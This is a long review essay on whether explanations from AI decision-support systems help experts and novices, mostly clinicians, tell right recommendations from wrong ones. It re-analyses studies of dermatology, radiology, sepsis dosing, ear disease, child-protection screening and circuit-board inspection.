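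Nagendran and colleagues have already collected some of the data a better test needs. They recorded each physician's doses before the recommendation appeared, tracked the physicians' eyes afterwards, and made the data public. Anyone could check whether physicians looked longer at the explanations as the gap between their own dose and the recommended one grew, and whether they stopped looking when the gap became very large. With 19 physicians, the answer would be rough. A proper test would need more physicians and explanations that differ between good and bad advice.

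## How experts and novices use explanations differently

In the financial experiments of the 1990s, experts and novices chose different kinds of explanation. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* (2006) reports a similar difference among insolvency professionals, who deal with companies that can't pay their debts. The participants made a complex judgement with the help of a working system. The 64 partners and managers counted as experts and the 82 less senior staff as novices, although the novices also did this kind of work for a living.

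Most earlier researchers had used simulated systems that gave only feedback explanations, which come after a conclusion. This system also defined terms and offered feedforward explanations, which were available while people were entering information. Novices used more feedforward explanations and definitions, while experts used more feedback explanations and more procedural ones, which describe the steps leading to a conclusion. For example, a junior employee might look up what a secured creditor is, while a partner might wait for the recommendation and then ask how the system reached it.

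The psychologist John Anderson's theory of learning predicts part of this pattern. People first learn a task as a set of facts, then turn the facts into procedures, which become automatic with practice. Novices still depend on the facts, so definitions help them. But experts already have their own procedures, so the theory doesn't explain why they would want to read the system's procedures. Perhaps they were comparing the system's steps with their own to check its recommendation.

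### Did the explanations persuade the experts?

The insolvency experts who used feedback explanations followed the system's recommendation more closely than those who didn't, and those who used more explanations followed it more closely still. So using explanations did not generally lead these experts to overrule the system.

The explanations may have persuaded the experts who opened them, but those experts may also have already been more willing to listen to the system. Suppose that 50 of 100 experts are open-minded and follow 70% of recommendations, while the other 50 are set in their views and follow 40%. Suppose also that reading an explanation changes nobody's mind. If 40 of the open-minded experts read the explanations but only 10 of the others do, the readers will follow 64% of recommendations and the non-readers 46%. The explanations would seem to have raised agreement by 18 points,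 even though they had no effect.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving only some people access to explanations, then comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, regardless of which explanations they opened. The insolvency experiment included this comparison, and people followed the system more when explanations were available. This suggests that the explanations persuaded some people, but the result combines experts and novices. It also doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the experts were right to be persuaded.

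### Experts who resist the system

*Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* (Nah and Benbasat, 2004) found that experts were harder to persuade than novices. The 18 experts regularly made commercial loan decisions and averaged 13 years' experience in financial analysis. The 27 novices were business students who had studied accounting but never practised financial analysis.

Everyone rated a fictional company on six scales from 1 to 10, including its ability to pay its debts and the quality of its management. They did this alone, then in groups of three with the system's analyses and explanations, and finally alone again. An assistant operated the computer so that no member could dominate the group by controlling the mouse.

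The system came from Dhaliwal's 1993 experiment and drew on the reasoning of six senior analysts. These analysts had also agreed on ratings for the company, so Nah and Benbasat could measure how far each group's final ratings were from the analysts' ratings.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance from the senior analysts (points, all six ratings) | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Movement towards the senior analysts (points) | 1.7 | 4.3 |
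| Remaining disagreement within the group (points) | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness of the system (out of 7) | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Experts and novices started about equally far from the senior analysts, but the novices moved more than twice as far towards them. The final difference was only about a third of a point per rating, based on six groups of experts and nine of novices. All the groups had the system, so some of the movement may have come from discussion within the groups. However, in an earlier study, Nah and Benbasat found that the explanations caused most of the shift in groups' judgements.

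Researchers have used two theories of persuasion to explain the experts' resistance. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people with enough knowledge and motivation judge an argument on its merits, while others rely more on cues such as the reputation of its source. This would make experts more critical readers. According to social judgment-involvement theory, people who are personally invested in an opinion feel uncomfortable when someone contradicts it. Experts may therefore also use their knowledge to defend their initial view.

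One expert's objection could fit either theory. The system had concluded that the company was accepting lower sales relative to its assets in exchange for a higher profit margin. The expert called this "a dangerous conclusion", because the higher margin could have another cause and the low sales could be "just bad management". The objection is sound, but someone who wanted to defend an earlier rating might also have looked for it.

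Researchers can tell scrutiny from defensiveness only if the system is sometimes wrong. Experts who scrutinise its reasons should accept its right conclusions more often than its wrong ones, while those who are only defending a position should reject both about equally. Nah and Benbasat's system always reflected the senior analysts' views, so their experiment could not distinguish the two. If the analysts were right, the experts' resistance made them less accurate than the students. But experienced people can reasonably disagree about the quality of a company's management, and these experts often disagreed with each other too.

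Their result is compatible with that of the insolvency experiment, because experts who read explanations may follow a system more than experts who don't, yet still be harder to persuade than novices.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included both right and wrong recommendations. In one part, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. They first learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as an asymmetric shape, an irregular border and several colours. Each person then saw 12 photographs, and the system was right about 10 of them.

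Xu and colleagues' own system made the diagnoses, and the language model GPT-4V wrote the explanations. Their prompt gave GPT-4V the system's diagnosis and requested reasons based on the warning signs, limited to those it was certain of. So when the system was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer with signs that the participants had just learned to look for.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
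|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Either difference could be due to chance on its own, but taken together, written explanations made accuracy depend significantly more on whether the system was right. They raised overall accuracy only because the system was right five times out of six. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy.

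With written explanations, lay people gained 13.4 points when the system was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong, but they had more to lose than to gain because they were right about 70% of the time without the AI. If that rate held for both the images the system got right and those it got wrong, they could gain at most 30 points on the former and lose at most 70 on the latter. On that assumption, they accepted about 45% of the right recommendations they had disagreed with (s1) when given written explanations (13.4 ÷ 30), and about 29% when given the diagnosis alone. They gave up about 30% of their right answers (s0) with written explanations and 21% with the diagnosis alone.

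These estimates are rough because people may also have found the images that the system got wrong harder to judge. If lay people were initially right on only half of those images, s0 would be about 42% with written explanations and 29% without, almost the same as s1. Either way, both rates were higher with written explanations, as expected if explanations merely persuade.

Lay people also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and for how much it helped with diagnosis. When the system was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still improved lay people's accuracy by roughly 10 points more than heat maps or similar images did. But the dermatologists agreed only moderately with each other, so the distinction between good and poor explanations is imprecise.

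### Did expertise protect the physicians?

The 153 primary care physicians in the study instead had to name the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, and could list up to three possibilities. With the AI's help, their first choice was right 33% of the time, up from 11.5%. When the system was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' training protected them. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This account is plausible, but the physicians' first diagnosis was wrong almost nine times out of ten, so they were usually checking the AI against a wrong answer.

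Their low starting accuracy also means that wrong recommendations could hardly lower it further. If they were right on 11.5% of the images the system got wrong, they could lose at most 11.5 percentage points. If wrong advice made them give up 30% of their right answers, the rate estimated for lay people with written explanations, they would lose only about 3.5 points. At the same rate, the emergency physician, who is right 80% of the time, would lose 24 points. Xu and colleagues report changes of 0 to 2.1 points across the different formats, and each physician saw only two or three wrong recommendations. A study of this size could easily miss a difference between physicians and lay people in how readily they give up a right answer.

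The accuracy figures also don't show when a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to the system's wrong diagnosis. The physicians typed in their diagnoses, so researchers could count how often they adopted the system's wrong answer. This count would be a much better test than accuracy of whether physicians resisted wrong advice.

The physicians clearly resisted correct recommendations. The system was right about 79% of the time, so anyone who always followed it would have been far more accurate than 33%. If the physicians lost nothing when it was wrong, their improvement implies that they switched their first choice to the system's diagnosis in only about three in ten of the cases where it was right and they had started with a different one. They were less dismissive when listing possibilities, since their improvement on the full list of three implies that they added about two-thirds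 of the correct diagnoses they had left out. Listing the AI's answer as a possibility is reasonable when a photograph is the only evidence. But Nah and Benbasat's idea that experts defend their own view explains the low rate of switching at least as well as the idea that experts recognise errors does.

The physicians' results for each format are also less certain than they look.

| What physicians saw | Improvement in first-choice accuracy (points) |
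|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score only | 25.8 |
| With a heat map | 21.6 |
| With similar images | 21.0 |
| With a written explanation | 17.7 |

The clinicians in Zewe's report did best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference between the diagnosis alone and written explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The true effect of written explanations could be a substantial harm or even a small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists did slightly better with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone (82.7% against 79.9%), a statistically significant difference.

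Written explanations may also have helped by making the physicians' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. If this held in practice, doctors could rely more on their confidence when deciding whether to ask a dermatologist. But the correlation appears to compare physicians with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them could tell which of their own diagnoses were doubtful.

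### Seeing the AI's answer first

About half of the participants in each group diagnosed each image alone and then saw the AI's answer. The others saw the image and the AI's answer together, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the answer disappeared. Everyone therefore had two chances to think about each image.

Whether lay people and physicians saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment made no detectable difference to either group's final accuracy. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because seeing the AI's advice first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who deferred fully was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first.

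This figure is weak evidence because the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order. Each had about 19 physicians, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to about four people. Order did not have a statistically significant effect on physicians' deference with any format. Among lay people, the share who deferred fully was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this could also be due to chance.

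The measure also works poorly for physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two such images wrong, so she would probably count as fully deferential. The measure works better for lay people, since someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has only a 9% chance of getting both images wrong.

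The same problem affects another of the study's findings, that people who defer most are the least accurate on their own. Before they saw the AI's answer, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the others. But people who are good at judging moles are more likely to be right on one of the two cases the AI got wrong, which is enough to classify them as non-deferential. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if skill had no effect on deference.

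Physicians classed as deferential did worse on short puzzles that test whether people question their first thought. In one puzzle, 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds, and people must say how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages. The answer is 10 seconds, but many people say 50. People who check the obvious answer to a puzzle may also check an AI's diagnosis, though better puzzle-solvers may also be better at diagnosis.

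### Medical students on the physicians' task

Comparing the physicians with lay people mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of the task, because the lay people only judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had to name a skin disease from hundreds of possibilities. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations misled them more.

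The comparison between students and physicians is better evidence that expertise matters, because both groups chose from the same list of diseases and saw the same kinds of advice. The shared task also makes it less likely that the physicians resisted wrong advice only because the task was hard. In the combined group, people who said they knew more about skin disease were less likely to defer.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, after adjusting for age, experience and other differences. But the measure also depends on how accurate people are without the AI. Suppose the students would have been right 8% of the time on their own, and that both groups ignored the AI entirely. About 85% of the students and 78% of the physicians would get two images wrong and so count as deferential.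 The groups would differ by more than six points even though neither relied on the AI.

Comparing the physicians with students also can't make up for the physicians' lack of expertise in this task. They had an average of six years' practice, but in primary care, and the photographs included rare conditions such as a lymphoma of the skin. Dermatologists would be the domain experts in naming skin diseases from photographs. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians more evidence when they disagree with the AI, but did not test this.

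### Radiologists and other physicians

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating expertise in the task by comparing 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

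A senior radiologist had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human colleague. Two X-rays had no usable arrows, so the analysis covers the other six.

The arrows raised accuracy by 3.4 points among the radiologists and 5.7 points among the other physicians, but only the second increase was statistically significant. The two effects differ by only about two points, which doesn't establish that the arrows helped non-radiologists more. Radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the other physicians. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seem to have helped radiologists considerably.

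Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may not need arrows on an X-ray once they have read the written findings, because they already know where to look. A physician who reads fewer X-rays may know what a collapsed lung is but still have trouble finding its edge.

All the advice in the study was correct, so being accurate meant agreeing with it. The arrows increased agreement, but they may have done so by helping people see the abnormality or just by making the advice more convincing. The study didn't test how arrows would affect agreement with wrong advice. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and Gaube and colleagues expect that the physicians in their own study would have failed too.

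In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, lung-cancer specialists and other doctors improved about equally when using a system that was sometimes wrong. Ten specialists and ten other doctors each assessed ten real patients, first alone and then with the system's predictions and feature attributions. When they predicted whether a patient's disease would be brought under control, sensitivity (the share of positive cases they identified) rose from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, although the doctors became slightly worse at identifying negative cases. Nobody saw predictions without explanations, so the gains may have come entirely from the predictions.

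### When people already know the answer

Expertise also varies from case to case. A radiologist may recognise a common fracture at once but be unsure about a rare tumour. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked at this kind of difference in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by asking people how well they knew each problem.

The participants were high-school graduates who were not recruited as experts. For each difficult problem in mathematics, physics or chemistry, they first said whether they knew how to solve it, then judged whether an AI's answer was right. Half of the answers were. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, reasons why the answer was right, or reasons for and against it.

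| What people saw | Judgements right when they knew the answer | When they might solve it with more time | When they couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Full reasoning | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Reasons for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Reasons for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation, while people who were less sure did better with any of the explanations. This makes sense, because someone who has already solved a problem can compare her answer with the AI's without reading its reasons. Reasons against a right answer might even make her doubt it. If that happened to professionals, it would be a problem for the proposal to show experts evidence on both sides.

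But the advantage over a summary was less than one point, and the larger differences may be based on very few judgements. Each group had 25 people, with eight problems each, and Palod and colleagues had chosen problems that most of the participants could not solve. People who knew the answer and saw reasons on both sides had an accuracy of 61.5%, which is what 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give.

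The people who said they knew the answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, while the others did not. Committing to an answer may have helped them judge the AI's, regardless of how much they knew. Some of them may also have been wrong about knowing the answer.

Across all levels of familiarity, reasons in favour of the answer persuaded people to accept more answers, right or wrong, as sceptics expect. They accepted 74% of right answers, up from 60% with no explanation, and 58% of wrong ones, up from 54%. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and the same 54% of wrong ones as people who saw no explanation, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' claim that it had the same persuasive effect. People who saw reasons for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and only 47% of wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60% both with the full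 reasoning and with reasons for and against, compared with 54% for the answer alone.

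## Do explanations help experts decide when to overrule the system?

Experts can often tell a right recommendation from a wrong one without any explanation. Let s1 be the rate at which they switch to the system's recommendation when it is right, and s0 the rate when it is wrong. An explanation helps them tell the difference only if it makes the gap between s1 and s0 wider than it is with the recommendation alone.

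### Overruling without an explanation

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums. Three were professors of otology (ear medicine), and ten were senior or junior residents (doctors in specialist training). For each photograph, they chose between chronic otitis media (here, a hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again with an AI system's answer on the screen, but no confidence score, heat map or other explanation.

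Their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They then accepted the AI's answer 395 times, and 379 of those diagnoses were right. They rejected it 104 times, and 33 of those diagnoses were right. We can't calculate s1 and s0 directly from these counts because there were three possible answers, so in the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis, the AI may have been right or also wrong.

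The figures still set limits on s1, the share of right recommendations that clinicians accepted, and s0, the share of wrong ones they accepted. If the AI was right in all 71 cases, clinicians accepted 379 of 450 right recommendations (84%) and 16 of 49 wrong ones (33%). Each of the 71 cases in which the AI was wrong would raise the first percentage and lower the second, so s1 was at least 84% and s0 at most 33%. The AI misdiagnosed only five photographs, and 13 clinicians read each one, for a total of 65 readings. The AI was therefore wrong in at most 16 of the 71 cases (65 − 49), so s1 was at most 87% and s0 at least 25%.

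| | Disagreements | Accepted (right) | Rejected (final answer right) | s1 | s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 50 (48) | 26 (11) | 76–79% | 13–15% |
| Senior residents | 187 | 157 (152) | 30 (14) | 90–94% | 20–26% |
| Junior residents | 236 | 188 (179) | 48 (8) | 82–85% | 36–53% |
| All | 499 | 395 (379) | 104 (33) | 84–87% | 25–33% |

The clinicians saw only the photograph and the AI's answer, yet as a group they had a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the two rates. The professors were the hardest to mislead, adopting a wrong answer only twice, but they also rejected more than a fifth of the correct recommendations they disagreed with. With the AI's help they were right 90% of the time, less often than the senior residents (94%) or the AI alone (95%).

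The clinicians were good at telling the system's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, but they still weren't more accurate than the system. They ended up right in 412 of the 499 disagreements (83%), while the system was right in 87% to 90% of them, so the clinicians would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation. When a system is wrong on only one photograph in 20, an expert has to be very selective about overruling it to improve on its accuracy.

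The professors' s0 is based on two mistakes, and everyone's s0 is based on the same five photographs. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because people don't always give the same answer three months apart. Clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis 33 times even though the AI's diagnosis was the same. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports the same pattern among specialists looking for early cancer in the gullet, who sometimes dropped a correct decision after seeing a correct AI suggestion.

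Automation bias, at least in its usual form, can't be the main cause of the professors' new errors, though Yi and colleagues suggest it may explain some of them. The professors lost 15 correct diagnoses between the two sessions, and adopting the AI's answer can account for at most two of those.

Nobody in the study saw an explanation, so it can't show that explanations help. It also had no comparison group, so the AI's own effect can't be separated from the effects of memory and three months of practice. The study does provide a baseline for readings made without explanations. The median reading took three seconds in both sessions, which suggests that readers would have had little time to consider an explanation.

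A similar case outside medicine comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of future harm, such as a child's removal from home. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by replacing real values with zero, so staff had seen some wrong scores for over a year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

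The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of cases flagged this way, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

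The tool displayed neither reasons nor inputs. But staff had heard the call, could open the county's records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. If the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, staff could still find the right number in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation listing the inputs might have exposed the error, but that staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

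These figures are weaker evidence than s1 and s0 would be, because nobody recorded what the staff thought before they saw a score, and some may have paid it little attention. Also, a "wrong" score here means one that the tool miscalculated, which isn't necessarily a poor assessment of the child. But the figures come from real decisions by trained staff, which would be very hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

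### The first comparisons

Some experiments that report benefits from explanations don't show whether explanations help experts decide when to overrule the system, because all the advice was correct and participants had no reason to overrule it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has this limitation, as does Gaube and colleagues' study of arrows on X-rays. The more useful experiments included wrong recommendations or at least compared a recommendation that had an explanation with one that didn't.

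In an early sepsis study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients taken from hospital records. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. This experiment was separate from the same group's eye-tracking study.

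The recommendation alone shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without help, compared with 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient regardless of what they were shown.

The explanation only listed the five measurements that best matched the average of the patient's group, so, like the chart in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, it gave no reason for the dose. Several doctors said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. On average, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained recommendations more closely.

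There is no agreed right dose for these patients, so the experiment can't measure the gap. But it is evidence against the idea that any explanation persuades, because doctors' doses should have moved further if they had found the list of variables convincing. The average could also have stayed the same because doctors moved towards good recommendations and away from bad ones, but nothing in the results suggests this.

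*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was a much harder test of whether explanations expose systematic errors. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

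One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces an X-ray on which the model's heat map highlights the bones instead of the lungs. Bone density indicates a patient's age. Amann and colleagues hoped explanations would expose this kind of systematic fault, and a clinician needed no knowledge of AI to see that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia.

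| | Change from accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered accuracy by 11 points, and heat maps recovered about two of those points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the drop, but they did not restore accuracy. Jabbour's explanation, in the university's article, is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who takes the coloured area as a hint about where to look will not learn anything about the model when the heat map highlights a collarbone.

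The participants were hospital clinicians with a median age of 34, and most presumably read X-rays as part of a wider job. Radiologists might have reacted differently to a heat map that missed the lungs.

Written explanations seemed to be worse. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 X-rays with a finding suggested by an AI system, such as pneumonia, and said whether it was present. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, and with a heat map, a written explanation, or both for the rest. The system was right 70% of the time.

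People were about equally accurate with all four displays overall, but not when the system was wrong. In those cases, they were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They also liked written explanations best. They judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same model made both systems' suggestions.

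### What the work of 2026 confirms and revises

The newer evidence mostly confirms that professionals gain little from an explanation once they have the recommendation. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 health professionals each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The search ended in May 2025, so the review mostly covers the earlier generation of experiments. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

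*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one of the better-designed experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians also did no better with any kind of explanation than with the diagnosis alone.

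Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons from a language model seem at first to be an exception. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz to 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

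An experiment randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, with at most a brief comment. The third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each. The fourth saw GPT-4's chain of thought, ending in one diagnosis. The fourth group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI, 9.7 points higher than the list group, and 7.2 points higher than the single-diagnosis group.

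Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. They also report how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, so readers can check this conclusion directly. In the table, radiologists "followed" GPT-4 if they gave its diagnosis, or the first one if it listed several.

| What radiologists saw | Followed right diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Followed wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
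|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| List of five | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Chain of thought | 91% | 94% | no cases | 30% |

Compared with the single diagnosis, GPT-4's chain of thought did not help radiologists reject wrong answers. They followed about 30% of wrong answers with the reasoning and 25% to 31% without it. They did follow more of the right answers, but nearly all of that increase came from cases in which GPT-4 had reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning. Radiologists followed 94% of those answers, though checking the reasoning should have made them hesitate.

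Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 itself, which was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 75% when it did not. That extra right answer in every 20 cases could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, if radiologists who would otherwise have missed the case followed the AI nine times out of ten. On the cases where the quality of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations was the same in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. It still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. But its advantage over the single diagnosis was only just significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

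So the gap may have widened a little, through s1 and not through s0. That is still better than in Kayser and colleagues' study, where written explanations made people more likely to accept errors. One reason for the difference may be that Kayser and colleagues' participants were not radiologists. Xu and colleagues likewise found that written explanations misled medical students more than physicians. GPT-4's much longer reasons, at almost 190 words, may also have contributed by giving knowledgeable readers more to disagree with. The 2024 warning about written explanations is therefore best supported for people with limited experience of the task.

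The list of five diagnoses is the new cause for concern, because radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but lower down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking about what is missing, even though such lists are ordinary medical practice and might be expected to encourage doctors to consider alternatives. The justifications were also short, and each one supported its own diagnosis. Miller's proposal to provide evidence on both sides would add evidence against the first choice, which the list lacked.

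None of these radiologists gave a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so the table shows how often they followed GPT-4 but not how often they changed their minds to do so. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists, so they could have become more accurate by following it more often, even without checking its diagnoses.

Experts' impressions of whether explanations help are no more reliable in the new studies than in the old ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), both junior and senior clinicians felt more confident about insulin doses when the recommendations came with explanations. Accuracy improved for the juniors but hardly changed for the seniors.

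### When explanations helped

The clearest case of explanations helping comes from a factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran the same experiment with two kinds of expert. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 workers averaging almost 14 years' experience checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen half of each group also saw a heat map.

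| | Followed right AI, score only | Followed right AI, with heat map | Followed wrong AI, score only | Followed wrong AI, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5% | 98.6% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists | 72.4% | 82.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The factory workers' improvements in both directions were statistically significant. Most of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone. They also took no longer, at about five seconds an image.

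Both rates went up for the radiologists, which looks like persuasion. But these figures also include cases where the radiologist would have agreed with the AI anyway. Including them hides more of the change when the AI is right, because radiologists initially disagree with it less often in those cases.

If the radiologists alone would have been right on 65% of the X-rays, regardless of whether the AI was right, they would have disagreed with 35% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. The heat map would then have made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagreed, both when it was right (s1, from 21% to 49%) and when it was wrong (s0, from 11% to 22%). The gap between s1 and s0 would have grown from 10 to 27 points, and discrimination (d′) would have risen from about 0.4 to 0.75. But if they would have been right on 60% alone, the gap still widens while d′ falls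 slightly. The published rates therefore don't show whether the radiologists became better judges of the AI or only readier to accept it. Either way, they did better with heat maps, getting about 79% of the images right compared with 71% without them, while the AI was right on 90%.

The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, the same number as in the ear-disease study. The workers may have caught its errors partly because those five images happened to be easy.

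The heat maps probably helped the factory workers more because the answer was easy to check than because the workers were experts. The maps coloured the parts of a circuit board that differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look there, see whether a component was missing, and overrule the AI at once if it wasn't. A radiologist who looks where a heat map is red, by contrast, still has to decide whether a faint shadow on a lung is a lesion or a blood vessel. Untrained people recruited online gained almost as much from the heat maps on the circuit-board task (6.3 points of accuracy, averaged over good and defective boards, against 7.7 for the workers).

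An explanation can let experts check one part of a recommendation but not another. To stage a cancer, a radiologist finds the lesions on a scan and then applies rules about their size, number and position. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists used one kind of explanation to verify the lesions the system had found, and they caught errors in individual lesions. They could not use it to check how the system had got from the lesions to the stage.

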